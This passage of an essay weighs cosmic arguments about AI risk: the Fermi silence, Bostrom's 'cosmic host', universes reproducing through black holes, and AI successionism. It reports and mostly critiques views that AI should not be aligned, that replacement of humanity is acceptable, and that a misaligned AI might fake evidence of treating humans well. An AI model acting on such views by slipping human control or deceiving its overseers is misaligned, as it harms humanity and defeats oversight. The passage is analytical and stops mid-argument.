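Intelligent life might also be so rare that we would see no other civilizations however dangerous AI was. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) gives the example of a planet with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Nine in ten civilizations would fail at that point, but there would be too few for anyone to observe the failures. The paper still argues that the absence of visible civilizations should substantially lower the share of existential risk that people attribute to AI.

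*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* takes this reasoning far enough to argue that, unless humanity is unique, something must stop civilizations before they grow much beyond our present scale, so an AI that consumed ever more resources is not a serious worry.

### How surprising the silence is

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows why humanity could easily be alone. It begins with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars, where intelligent life requires nine conditions. The probability of each condition is unknown, but is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every condition gives each star a 1 in a billion chance of intelligent life, which implies about 100 civilizations in the galaxy. The chance of an empty galaxy then appears to be less than 1 in 10⁴³.

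If the calculation keeps the uncertainty, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, even though the average number of civilizations is still 100. Sometimes several of the nine probabilities are very low, and their product is so small that even 100 billion stars are not enough to make a civilization likely.

Sandberg and his coauthors then apply the same method to published estimates for the Drake equation. They repeatedly choose one published value at random for each factor and multiply the values. The median result is 100 detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but the results also imply about a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The published values probably understate the uncertainty. The rate at which life arises from nonliving matter depends on chemistry that nobody understands well, and the researchers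 think estimates of it should span at least 200 orders of magnitude.

The fact that we see no other civilizations is therefore fairly weak evidence that civilizations destroy themselves. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that they nearly always do, and a 30 percent probability that we are alone in the galaxy for other reasons. Seeing no one is almost certain if they do and at least 30 percent likely if they don't, so it should raise the 10 percent to at most about 27 percent. Sandberg and colleagues also point out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain why we see no one. If even 1 percent of a very large number of civilizations survived, we should still expect to see some of them.

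People who accept SIA cannot rely on this result so easily. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains that, under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence against theories on which life almost never reaches our stage, so the filter seems more likely to be ahead of us. But SIA also favors worlds with many computer simulations of people like us, and civilizations would need to survive a long time to run them. Tristan Cook, who rebuilt the grabby aliens model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports that SIA does not imply that humanity is doomed when his version includes such simulations.

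### Whether a cosmic host would want us to hurry

Other civilizations might also have wishes that humanity ought to respect. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could include galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the creators of a simulation in which we live. Bostrom considers a host likely because one could exist in several independent ways. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations, even if none were close to us.

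The host's members might have developed shared norms through direct contact or by predicting one another's choices. The members could even influence places they can't reach, if people there care about what the host does elsewhere and expect it to respond to their behavior. Bostrom thinks humanity would have moral and practical reasons to follow such norms. He compares us to a guest who respects the rules of a house, even those that seem odd. He recommends humility, and thinks it may be wrong to insist that human values prevail everywhere. He thinks people should instead try to build superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and limits its demands.

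Bostrom suggests that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, because it would be better than humans at working out what the norms are and acting on them. He considers three ways in which timing could matter to the host:

- **The passage of time.** Bostrom tentatively considers this fairly unimportant. A century is negligible on an astronomical scale, although the host may care about the people who would die in the meantime.
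- **Whether anyone ever builds superintelligence.** This seems important, and it favors earlier development, since most delays probably increase the chance that it never happens.
- **What the superintelligence is like.** This could matter a great deal, but Bostrom doesn't know whether earlier or later development would produce one that the host preferred.

The second consideration is mainly an objection to pauses that could become permanent. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer is a year ahead and stops voluntarily to check its safety measures. That pause is likely to end by itself, because competitors would eventually catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all advanced AI, and public opposition hardens while the agencies enforcing the ban grow stronger. Bostrom thinks the second pause is more likely to prevent superintelligence forever.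 If a pause did not significantly raise that risk, the host might prefer humanity to solve alignment first.

The host's attitude to alignment would depend on who its members are. Human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. A misaligned AI might want unlimited resources, which would make it a worse neighbor. But if the host's members were mostly misaligned AIs, and failures of alignment usually produced the same goal, they might welcome another AI with that goal.

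Commentators in 2026 have questioned how many assumptions the idea requires. Advanced civilizations would need to have stable preferences about distant places and coordinate across enormous distances, and alien minds may not reason in ways that lead to agreement. If one civilization could impose its wishes on the rest, following those wishes might be prudent without being morally required. A superintelligence would also have to discover the host's norms, and thinking harder may not be enough to establish whether a host exists. Humility is little help in designing an AI if nobody can say what the AI should defer to.

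A related suggestion is that even a misaligned AI might spare humanity, in case it later met civilizations that judged it by how it had treated its makers. Keeping people alive would use a tiny share of a galaxy's resources. This gives a little hope to people who care mainly about those now alive. But distant civilizations would find it hard to check how humans were doing, so an AI that wanted only a good reputation might fake the evidence or keep people alive in miserable conditions.

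## The view that universes evolve and intelligence helps them reproduce

Some writers think that advanced civilizations make new universes, so universes that produce such civilizations become more common. This idea extends Lee Smolin's cosmological natural selection, first published in 1992, in which intelligence has no role. Someone who agreed with these writers might conclude that building a more capable intelligence matters more than protecting humanity.

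### How universes could evolve

Physics does not explain why the masses of particles and the strengths of forces have the values they do, yet small changes to many of these constants would leave a universe without long-lived stars. Smolin (2008), in *The status of cosmological natural selection*, explains the values with two hypotheses. The first is that matter falling into a black hole "bounces" and expands as a new universe instead of ending at a point of infinite density. The second is that the new universe inherits its parent's constants with small random changes.

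Universes that make more black holes would have more offspring, most of which would resemble them. Suppose one kind of universe makes 11 black holes for every 10 that another makes. After 100 generations, the first kind will have about 14,000 times as many descendants (1.1¹⁰⁰). Over time, nearly all universes should come close to a peak, where almost any small change in the constants would reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same. Smolin claims only that the peak is local, so very different constants might produce even more black holes.

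If our universe is typical, it should be near such a peak. Most of its known black holes come from massive stars, which form in cold clouds of gas. Carbon monoxide cools these clouds by radiating heat away, and carbon dust shields them from ultraviolet light. Constants that favor black holes would therefore also favor carbon and stars, both of which life needs. McCabe (2018), in *Extending cosmological natural selection*, points out that universes could evolve by natural selection even if the best constants for making black holes ruled out life.

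### The neutron star test

The best-known test concerns neutron stars, the dense remnants that some massive stars leave when they explode. A remnant above a certain mass collapses into a black hole, so a lower maximum mass should mean more black holes. The maximum may depend on the mass of the strange quark. If this quark is light enough, particles called kaons can collect in the star's core and make it easier to compress, which would lower the maximum mass. The quark's mass has little effect on how massive stars form and explode, so selection should have favored a value that keeps the maximum low. Vaas writes in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* that a heavy strange quark would mean at most a tenth as many black holes.

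Smolin originally put the maximum mass of a neutron star at about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997), he wrote that a neutron star above 2.5 solar masses would cleanly refute the theory. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), the physicists Brown, Lee and Rho wrote that a star of about 2 solar masses would seriously undermine or falsify it. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin revised the prediction to less than 2 solar masses, because newer models of stars with kaons allowed masses up to that value.

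Astronomers have since found heavier stars. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, estimate one at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses from the brightness and motion of its faint companion. The most reliable measurements instead use the slight delay of a pulsar's radio signals as they pass through its companion's gravity. This method puts one star at 1.937 ± 0.014 solar masses and another at 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses.

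| Possible limit, in solar masses | Current evidence |
|---|---|
| About 1.6 | Contradicted by the star at 1.937 ± 0.014 |
| Just under 2 | Probably contradicted, but not by radio measurements alone |
| 2.5 | Not contradicted by any securely identified neutron star |

The middle row depends on which measurements one trusts. Using all the heavy pulsars, Romani and colleagues find that the maximum must be at least 2.12 solar masses at the three-sigma level, a demanding statistical standard. Radio measurements alone give a lower bound of 1.93. One reason for caution about the optical method is that an estimate of 2.01 for another star relied partly on it, and radio measurements have now lowered that figure to 1.81.

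Other evidence favors a maximum neutron star mass above 2 solar masses. *Maximal mass of neutron stars constrained by neutron star observations* (Kasza and Wolf, 2026) combines nuclear theory, a neutron star collision and X-ray measurements of five pulsars, and finds that the most likely maximum is 2.2 to 2.3. An object detected through gravitational waves has a mass of about 2.59, which would exceed even the highest threshold, but it may be a black hole.

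In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, Bramante and Raj (2024) question whether the neutron star mass limit matters much to the theory. Observations of X-ray binaries show few objects between 2 and 5 solar masses. If exploding stars rarely leave remnants in that range, lowering the limit would create few additional black holes. Heavy neutron stars would then not refute the theory, but its best-known prediction would be a poor test of it.

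### Two other tests

Smolin also predicted that inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, depends on a single parameter. Larger differences in density after inflation would have made many more black holes directly from dense patches of matter. In the simplest models, however, they would also have made the universe exponentially smaller, leaving far fewer stars to collapse into black holes later. Without this trade-off, our universe would be far from a peak in black hole production. In 2012, Smolin considered the simple models consistent with all observations, but Bramante and Raj note that in some currently favored models with one parameter, larger density differences come with more expansion.

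His third prediction was that few massive stars formed before earlier stars had made much carbon and oxygen. This also looks doubtful, because clouds of hydrogen can cool and collapse without carbon, and the James Webb Space Telescope has found unexpectedly bright galaxies from the universe's first 500 million years, which may mean many stars formed very early.

Bramante and Raj accept that, at face value, the three tests could count as a refutation, but they reply that changing one constant at a time is a poor test of a complex system. For example, when researchers added eggs to kestrels' nests or took some away, the birds had fewer grandchildren in both cases. Their revised theory relies on heavy dark matter particles that would collect inside old white dwarfs and turn them into black holes over about 100 trillion years. More than 75 percent of the ordinary matter in galaxies could then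 end up in black holes, compared with about 1 percent in the original theory.

Experiments might detect such particles, but detecting them would not show that black holes contain universes. Giving up the test of changing one constant at a time also makes the theory harder to refute than the original.

### Whether black holes could pass on their constants

In *On cosmic natural selection*, the physicist Alexander Vilenkin argues that raising the cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, would increase the number of black holes. If expansion keeps accelerating forever, random quantum fluctuations will occasionally create black holes in otherwise empty space. The first would take around 10⁷¹ years to appear, but an endless future would eventually contain more of them than stars could ever make. A larger cosmological constant would make these fluctuations more frequent, so our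 universe would not be near a peak of black hole production.

Smolin replies that this argument extends known physics to about 10⁶⁰ times the present age of the universe, although dark energy might fade long before then. He adds that the same reasoning would also refute ordinary biology. Over an endless future, fluctuations would assemble more strands of DNA than living things ever had, yet biologists can still predict that nearly all DNA belongs to creatures that reproduce. McCabe considers Vilenkin's objection serious but notes that it too depends on untested physics.

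Leonard Susskind, in *Cosmic Natural Selection*, raises another source of new universes besides black holes. In some theories, inflation always continues somewhere and constantly produces new universes, which would vastly outnumber those from black holes. Smolin answers that both processes could occur, and that his predictions would still hold among universes with a long line of black hole ancestors. His reply makes the theories compatible, but it requires us to assume that our universe belongs to that group.

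Susskind's more damaging objection is that new universes would not inherit their parents' constants. Physicists have good reason to think black holes do not destroy information. He argues that this information must therefore remain outside the black hole, so a universe born inside could carry none of it from its parent. He also doubts that a violent bounce would leave the constants almost unchanged. Without inheritance, a universe that made many black holes would have many offspring, but they would be no better than other universes at making black holes, so natural selection could not work.

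Black holes exist, and star formation depends on the constants of physics. But it is conjecture that universes are born inside black holes, and also that they inherit their constants. Some theories of quantum gravity support a bounce at the Big Bang, but McCabe calls a bounce inside a black hole "highly speculative".

### How intelligence entered the theory

In Smolin's version, life is a byproduct of conditions that favor black holes. In 1994, the mathematician Louis Crane proposed in *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* that successful industrial civilizations would eventually make black holes themselves. They might make a few for scientific experiments and more for energy, since small black holes turn matter into radiation very efficiently.

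Crane suggests making black holes by focusing gamma-ray lasers from a sphere the size of a small asteroid onto a single point. He thinks this may be possible within a few centuries, although civilizations might not need black holes for energy for hundreds of billions of years. Even a few experimental black holes would give universes with civilizations slightly more offspring, and over many generations such universes would come to dominate. Crane calls this the meduso-anthropic principle, after jellyfish, whose two life stages produce each other, as civilizations and universes would.

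In *Are Black Hole Starships Possible* (2009), Crane and his coauthor add that selection would not favor civilizations that only captured existing black holes, because they would not increase the number of universes. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether black holes create universes at all.

In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Clément Vidal traces how others developed the idea. The cosmologist Edward Harrison argued in 1995 that Smolin's theory had no process favoring universes that life could inhabit. To fill this gap, he supposed that intelligent beings create universes in laboratories. Physicists had studied this possibility in 1987 but found that it would require energy densities far beyond current technology.

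James Gardner, a lawyer and author, went further in his "Selfish Biocosm" hypothesis, which proposes that universes copy themselves through intelligent life. He compares the process to the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself. In this analogy, the laws and constants of physics are the machine's blueprint, and intelligent life helps pass it on.

The futurist John Smart starts from technology instead of the constants of physics. He expects civilizations to use ever smaller and denser machines until they approach the density of black holes, which might then produce new universes. Vidal combines several of these ideas in what he calls cosmological artificial selection. A civilization would simulate many possible universes, choose one with the features it wanted, and create it. One motive would be to escape its own universe as usable energy ran out.

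Besides Smolin's conjectures, these versions assume that civilizations can make universes, want to make them, and pass on constants that lead to more civilizations. Vidal calls Smolin's theory a scientific speculation and his own a philosophical one.

### From cosmic reproduction to AI

An argument for accepting more risk from AI could go as follows:

1. Intelligent life helps universes to reproduce.
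2. AI would do this better than humans.
3. Helping universes to reproduce is good, and matters more than human survival.
4. People should therefore accept a high risk to humanity in order to build advanced AI soon.

There is little record of anyone using this reasoning. Smart probably comes closest, in a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams. He considers machine-based life inevitable and expects it to be more ethical and empathic than biological life. He also suggests that advanced civilizations might create a universe. But he does not argue for accepting more risk, and he thinks imagining dystopias and learning to prevent them is as important as having positive visions. He admits there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

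Even if intelligence helps universes reproduce, no particular civilization is necessary. Selection depends on the average number of offspring, so a universe could reproduce successfully while most of its civilizations failed, as an oak can when most of its acorns die. If Crane is right that almost every universe produces successful civilizations, other civilizations may well make universes whether or not anyone from Earth does.

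Crane's theory could also make people too confident. He suggests that history in such a universe would avoid countless disasters and find "an improbable path to success", and he wonders why humans did not discover the atomic bomb a few years earlier. Someone persuaded by this might lower their estimate of r₀, the risk of launching AI now. But any surviving civilization will find lucky escapes in its past, however dangerous its future is. And even if universes were selected for a higher average success rate, any one civilization could still fail.

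AI may well be better than humans at making universes. Crane imagines machines that use the whole output of a star, and thinks robotic factories might build them. But a misaligned AI would use this ability only if that served its goals. It might want black holes for energy, or it might have no use for them. An aligned AI could make universes too, so AI's greater ability is a reason to build it eventually, not to accept a higher risk of misalignment.

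The step from what selection favors to what is good is the weakest part of the argument. Selection explains why some traits are common, but it gives nobody a duty to spread them. On Earth it has favored wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. A universe also has no wishes that reproduction would satisfy. Vidal makes a separate ethical argument that the ultimate good is the endless continuation of evolution. Someone could accept either that claim or cosmological natural selection while rejecting the other.

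Selection among universes also does not require haste this century. In Smolin's model, a universe's success depends on how many offspring it has, not when it has them. Even if delay reduced that number, because a civilization could make universes at a steady rate for only 100 billion years, waiting ten years would lose just 1 in 10 billion of those universes. If an AI disaster would prevent humanity's successors from making any universes, even a tiny reduction in that risk would justify the wait.

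If a misaligned AI would make universes just as well, then on this view nothing would be lost if it killed everyone. There would still be little reason to hurry, because even a tiny improvement in the new universes would outweigh starting ten years earlier.

### Whether making universes would be good

On an impersonal view, if a civilization could create a million universes, each as valuable as everything it could achieve in its own, success would be about a million times as valuable. Like the prospect of settling space, that possibility would strengthen the case for patience.

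But new universes might contain more suffering than happiness. Natural selection among universes would favor those with more offspring, regardless of how well anyone in them lived. Crane counts Earth's repeated mass extinctions among the apparent signs of fine-tuning, since they were frequent enough to drive evolution and rare enough to let it continue. A universe could therefore be very good at producing civilizations because its living things went through billions of years of predation, disease and extinction.

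If the average new universe were worse than nothing, a civilization that made many of them could do more harm than it did good in its own universe. An AI disaster that prevented this could then be better than success, making the fallback value, b, greater than 1. More universes would raise the stakes but would not determine whether their value is positive or negative. People who agree about the physics could still disagree about this, for example because they weigh suffering and happiness differently.

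The answer also depends on how much control the creators would have. Vidal's civilization could simulate universes first and reject those with too much suffering, but simulations detailed enough to reveal suffering might contain beings who suffer. If Susskind is right, a universe made inside a black hole would inherit no information from its parent, so its creators could not choose its constants. They probably also could not shut it down or enter it to help anyone.

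Writers on artificial selection among universes have not settled these questions. In *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008), Vidal leaves humanity's ethical responsibility outside the paper's scope and refers readers to Gardner and Smart for two different views. A civilization would have plenty of time to work on the problem, since if it could make universes for 100 billion years, spending the first million deciding whether it should would take only 1 part in 100,000 of that time.

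## The view that a machine successor would carry on what matters

Some people think AI could continue what is valuable about humanity even if humanity died out. The journalist Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Samuel writes that they see AI as "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think it would be wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values.

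The statistician Olle Häggström has also criticized the view. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label covers too little. Many people in the technology industry reject replacement by AI but want humans to become digital beings, which Torres thinks would also end the human species. The difference matters for AI risk because someone who wants to upload her own mind needs an AI that cares what happens to her, while a successionist may not mind if developers lose control of AI.

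Successionism therefore raises b, the fallback value, which weakens the case for waiting.

### The case for an heir

The best-known image of this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described intelligent machines as humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988). For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. Humans began to pass on far more through culture, and Moravec expected machines to take over that culture and develop it without human bodies. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected people to retire comfortably, supported by taxes on robot-run companies, rather than to be massacred.

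Moravec also described an operation meant to show that a mind doesn't depend on biology. A robot surgeon simulates a small part of a patient's brain, checks that the simulation behaves just like the original, and lets it take over. The surgeon repeats this until a computer has replaced the whole brain. The patient is awake throughout and notices no change. Anyone who thinks this patient still matters has accepted that a machine can matter. But the patient began as a human, so we can learn little from the example about an AI with a different design and different goals.

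Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, describes the succession from humans to AI as an event in the history of the universe. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which is now producing designed beings. He describes humans, animals and plants as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Engineers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately and quickly, and the AIs they built could design other AIs. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

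He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad" and warns that being here first doesn't entitle humanity to control the future. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying "I think it would be OK" for humans to go if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument about AI between Google cofounder Larry Page and Elon Musk at a party. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to restrain it. In Tegmark's account, Page called Musk a "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were silicon-based. Page also worried that fear of AI would delay its benefits.

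The charge is serious because people have often dismissed others' interests on the basis of race, sex or species, and later generations have judged them harshly for it. If a digital mind had friendships, curiosity and a sense of humor, and could be happy or miserable, what it was made of would be a poor reason to ignore its interests.

But caring about a mind's interests doesn't require giving it power. Most people believe that strangers matter morally but would still refuse to let one with unknown aims rule the world. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer or be harmed in a way that matters from the question of whether it would be a "good successor", meaning that handing it the universe would be reasonable. An AI could suffer and still want to fill space with something worthless. Page's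 charge concerns the first question, while the fallback value depends mainly on the second.

### How a successor changes the calculation

Suppose developers lose control of an AI and it replaces humanity. There is a 30 percent chance that it creates a future as valuable as a good human one, and otherwise it creates nothing of value. The fallback value is

b = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

In the earlier example, waiting cut the risk of failure from 10 to 8 percent and was worthwhile if it lost less than 2.2 percent of the value of success. That assumed failure was worth nothing. With b at 0.3, the limit is

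(0.02 × 0.7) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.5 percent.

The limit falls further as the successor becomes more likely to be valuable:

| Chance that the successor is as valuable as a good human future | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.02% |
| 100% | None |

Even in the 99 percent row, the loss is far larger than the 2 parts in a billion lost to the expansion of space over ten years. On an impersonal view, successionism therefore favors haste only if waiting has some other large downside, such as the risk of another disaster in the meantime. The earlier estimates put that risk at between 0.1 and 1.7 percent over ten years. At 0.1 percent, launching now would be better only if the successor had more than about a 95 percent chance of being as good as humanity. At 1.7 percent, which includes the risk from AI itself, a chance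 of about 22 percent would be enough.

The example also leaves out successors that would be worse than nothing. If there were a 10 percent chance that an AI would fill space with suffering, and that outcome were as bad as a good human future is good, b would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

Some successionists expect machines to create far more value than humans ever could. Suppose a valuable successor would be worth ten times as much as the best future humans could achieve on their own. If losing control of AI had a 30 percent chance of producing such a successor, its expected value would be three times that of the best human future, so losing control would appear better than keeping it. But people who kept control could also build such a successor on purpose. If they were certain to do so, losing control would be worth only 30 percent as much as keeping it.

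A successionist could reply that people would never give up power voluntarily. If the chance that they would eventually build the better successor is q, success is worth 10q + (1 − q), which is less than 3 when q is below about 22 percent. Someone who prefers an accident must therefore believe that people are unlikely to choose the better successor even after long reflection, as well as thinking highly of machines.

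### Who would accept which successor

Very few people say that literally any machine successor would carry on what matters. Page comes close, but he was making a prediction. Tegmark reports that Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds go free. Someone who believes this should set b near 1 and see little point in slowing AI development.

Christiano thinks confidence that a machine successor would carry on what matters comes from comparing AI to the children we raise. He considers comparing it to the companies we create just as accurate. In his view, people who picture their digital children spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art should also picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximizing some strange kind of profit.

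Other successionists set conditions for the successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes a proposal by Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, for a "worthy successor" to humanity. He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. It must be conscious and keep extending what living things can do and experience. Faggella compares life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it, so a machine that put out the flame would not be worthy, however intelligent it was. He favors international governance of AI over a race to build it.

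In an episode of The Trajectory titled *If they're conscious, we should step aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees told Faggella that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. His condition for stepping aside is that these minds be conscious. Rees thinks losing our species would be less tragic than wasting the chance to start a much more varied future.

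A related group wants AI to take over decisions without necessarily replacing people. Forethought argued in 2026 that AIs should eventually make many of the most important choices because they would make them much better than people would. It favors AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy, since a future that locked in something like present human values would probably miss almost all possible value. People could survive and live well under this "handover". The proposal is for AI that has earned trust, and it doesn't make an accidental loss of control any less bad.

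The number of people who hold this view is uncertain. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, which is a personal impression rather than a survey result. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, denied in late November 2026 that he or the company supports it, but Williams argues that his and the company's writings suggest otherwise.

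### Those who only think it inevitable

A person can expect machines to take over without welcoming it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who expects AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he feared human extinction more.

Sutton gives four reasons to think succession inevitable:

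1. No government or organization can make humanity act on a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but neither he nor Sutton concluded that every kind of succession would be good. Sutton also counts humans who have enhanced themselves with AI as possible successors, and says that change should be voluntary.

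If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, only a fairly weak conclusion follows for AI policy. The fallback value depends on how good the successor would be, and inevitability is no evidence about that. Inevitability might mean that waiting can't reduce the risk of losing control, in which case r₀ and r₁ are about equal. But Sutton's reasons concern what will happen "eventually" and "over time", which is compatible with a delay of 50 years and with different successors depending on how people spend those years. Believing that succession is inevitable can also be comforting, which is one reason *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that the view will spread.

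### Musk's post about the stars

Musk's position on this view has become unclear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main program, and then is no longer needed. In April 2025, Musk wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader. On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

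Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and wrote that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it made Musk's final goal clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk was claiming that people were building a successor species. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described the post more mildly, as a new version of Musk's old warning, and described him as still concerned about AI safety.

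Musk's sentence doesn't show which reading is right. He didn't say that humans should disappear, and he didn't say whether the superintelligence would have to be conscious, kind or under human control. Taken literally, his sentence makes spreading through space enough for success, so even a misaligned AI would succeed if it expanded, and b would be 1. But a single sentence on social media is weak evidence that he believes this, especially since he had taken humanity's side in the argument with Page.

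### Whether the AI would be conscious

Two futures in which AI replaces humanity could differ greatly in value. The blogger Scott Alexander contrasts a good and a bad successor in *Should The Future Be Human?*. In the bad case, an AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Neither the AI nor any of its parts is conscious. It makes no art, does no science except to improve its paperclip technology, and destroys every record of human history to use their atoms.

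If value requires someone to experience it, an extremely intelligent AI that spread to the stars but was not conscious would leave the galaxy without any value. Intelligence and expansion are therefore poor signs of a worthy successor, even though they are much easier to observe than consciousness.

Consciousness would not be enough either. A conscious AI might be miserable, or it might be content while it pursued something trivial. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the machines are conscious. If they are, there is an 80 percent chance that their lives go well, and if their lives go well, a 75 percent chance that they build something as rich as a good human civilization. The chance of all three is

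0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3,

which is the figure in the earlier example. A person can be fairly optimistic about every condition and still conclude that the successor would probably be worth much less than humanity's future.

Disagreement about consciousness can produce very different values of b. Some philosophers think any system that processes information in the right way would be conscious, while others think consciousness requires a living body. With the other two chances unchanged, someone certain that the machines would be conscious would set b at 0.6, and someone certain they wouldn't be would set it at zero.

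### Whether value depends on human ties

Many people would object to being replaced by machines, even conscious and happy ones. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. It bases its objection on a preference for one's own kind. A parent prefers her own children to random strangers with similar qualities, and she doesn't need a theory on which her children are objectively better.

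A successionist might call this preference a bias, but people generally regard loyalty to family and friends as permissible, and often admirable, as long as it doesn't involve cruelty to others. Refusing to create a replacement for one's family wrongs nobody who already exists. The preference would be harder to defend if digital minds already existed and people mistreated them to keep control.

Such ties can also lower b without reducing it to zero. Suppose half of what someone values in the future depends on its connection to humanity, for example through her descendants, existing cultures and projects people have begun. Any happy and intelligent beings could provide the other half. If the successor has a 30 percent chance of providing that half, b is 0.15.

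Successionists often answer that the machines would be connected to us as our offspring. Sutton says that people can choose to see AIs as their children and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at handing over power to them. Parents don't plan every detail of their children's lives, but they do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but saw no reason that should stop people from teaching good values to children or to AIs.

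The comparison with children also depends on how the machines learn. In the same interview, Sutton praised AlphaZero, a game-playing program, for improving on its predecessor by learning from experience alone. An AI that learned only this way would inherit much less from humanity than one that learned from human books and conversations. It might be more capable, but the comparison with children would fit it less well.

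Some critics think even someone who doesn't care about human ties should prefer humanity to a machine successor. *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* addresses an imaginary reader who wants intelligence to flourish over the long term and doesn't mind what form it takes. One reason for that reader to favor humans is that we know they are conscious and have cared about art, knowledge and one another for thousands of years, while nobody has comparable evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

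### Whether a law of nature can give a reason

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, appeals to physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon and a coauthor published under pseudonyms, argues that the universe favors civilizations that are better at finding and using energy. It recommends following this "will of the universe" by speeding up technology and declares no special loyalty to biological life. Supporters have denied that they want to get rid of humans.

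The argument draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England about matter that receives energy from outside, as Earth's surface does from the Sun. In the underlying physics, a process that produces more entropy (roughly, one that spreads out more energy as heat) is harder to reverse. For a microscopic path and the same path run backwards,

P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^σ,

where σ is the entropy produced, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. Over time, some systems may therefore settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and releasing it as heat. England suggested that this could help to explain the origin of life.

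England's idea applies under particular conditions and doesn't imply that every system will use energy as fast as it can. Even if it did, no recommendation would follow, just as cosmic natural selection doesn't imply a duty to make universes. A natural tendency towards an outcome is not in itself a reason to pursue it.

The appeal to a law also faces a dilemma. If physics guarantees that intelligence will spread, a ten-year pause can't prevent it, and nobody needs to hurry. If physics leaves the outcome open, people have to decide which outcome is better, and they can't settle that by citing the law.

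Energy use is a poor measure of what is better. An AI that turned galaxies into paperclips might use as much energy as a civilization full of happy people. Someone who valued only energy use would have to rate them equally, which puts b close to 1 whatever the machine wants or feels. Sutton's stages of the universe have a similar weakness, because the fact that stars came after dust and life came after planets doesn't show that whatever comes after humanity will be an improvement.

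### Why setting conditions favors going slowly

A conditional successionist wants a particular kind of machine to inherit the future, so she loses a great deal if the wrong kind does. Waiting can help her even if it doesn't make human control any more secure. Suppose the risk of losing control stays at 10 percent, but research during the wait raises the chance that an escaped AI would be a worthy successor from 30 to 50 percent. The version of the inequality that allows b to change gives

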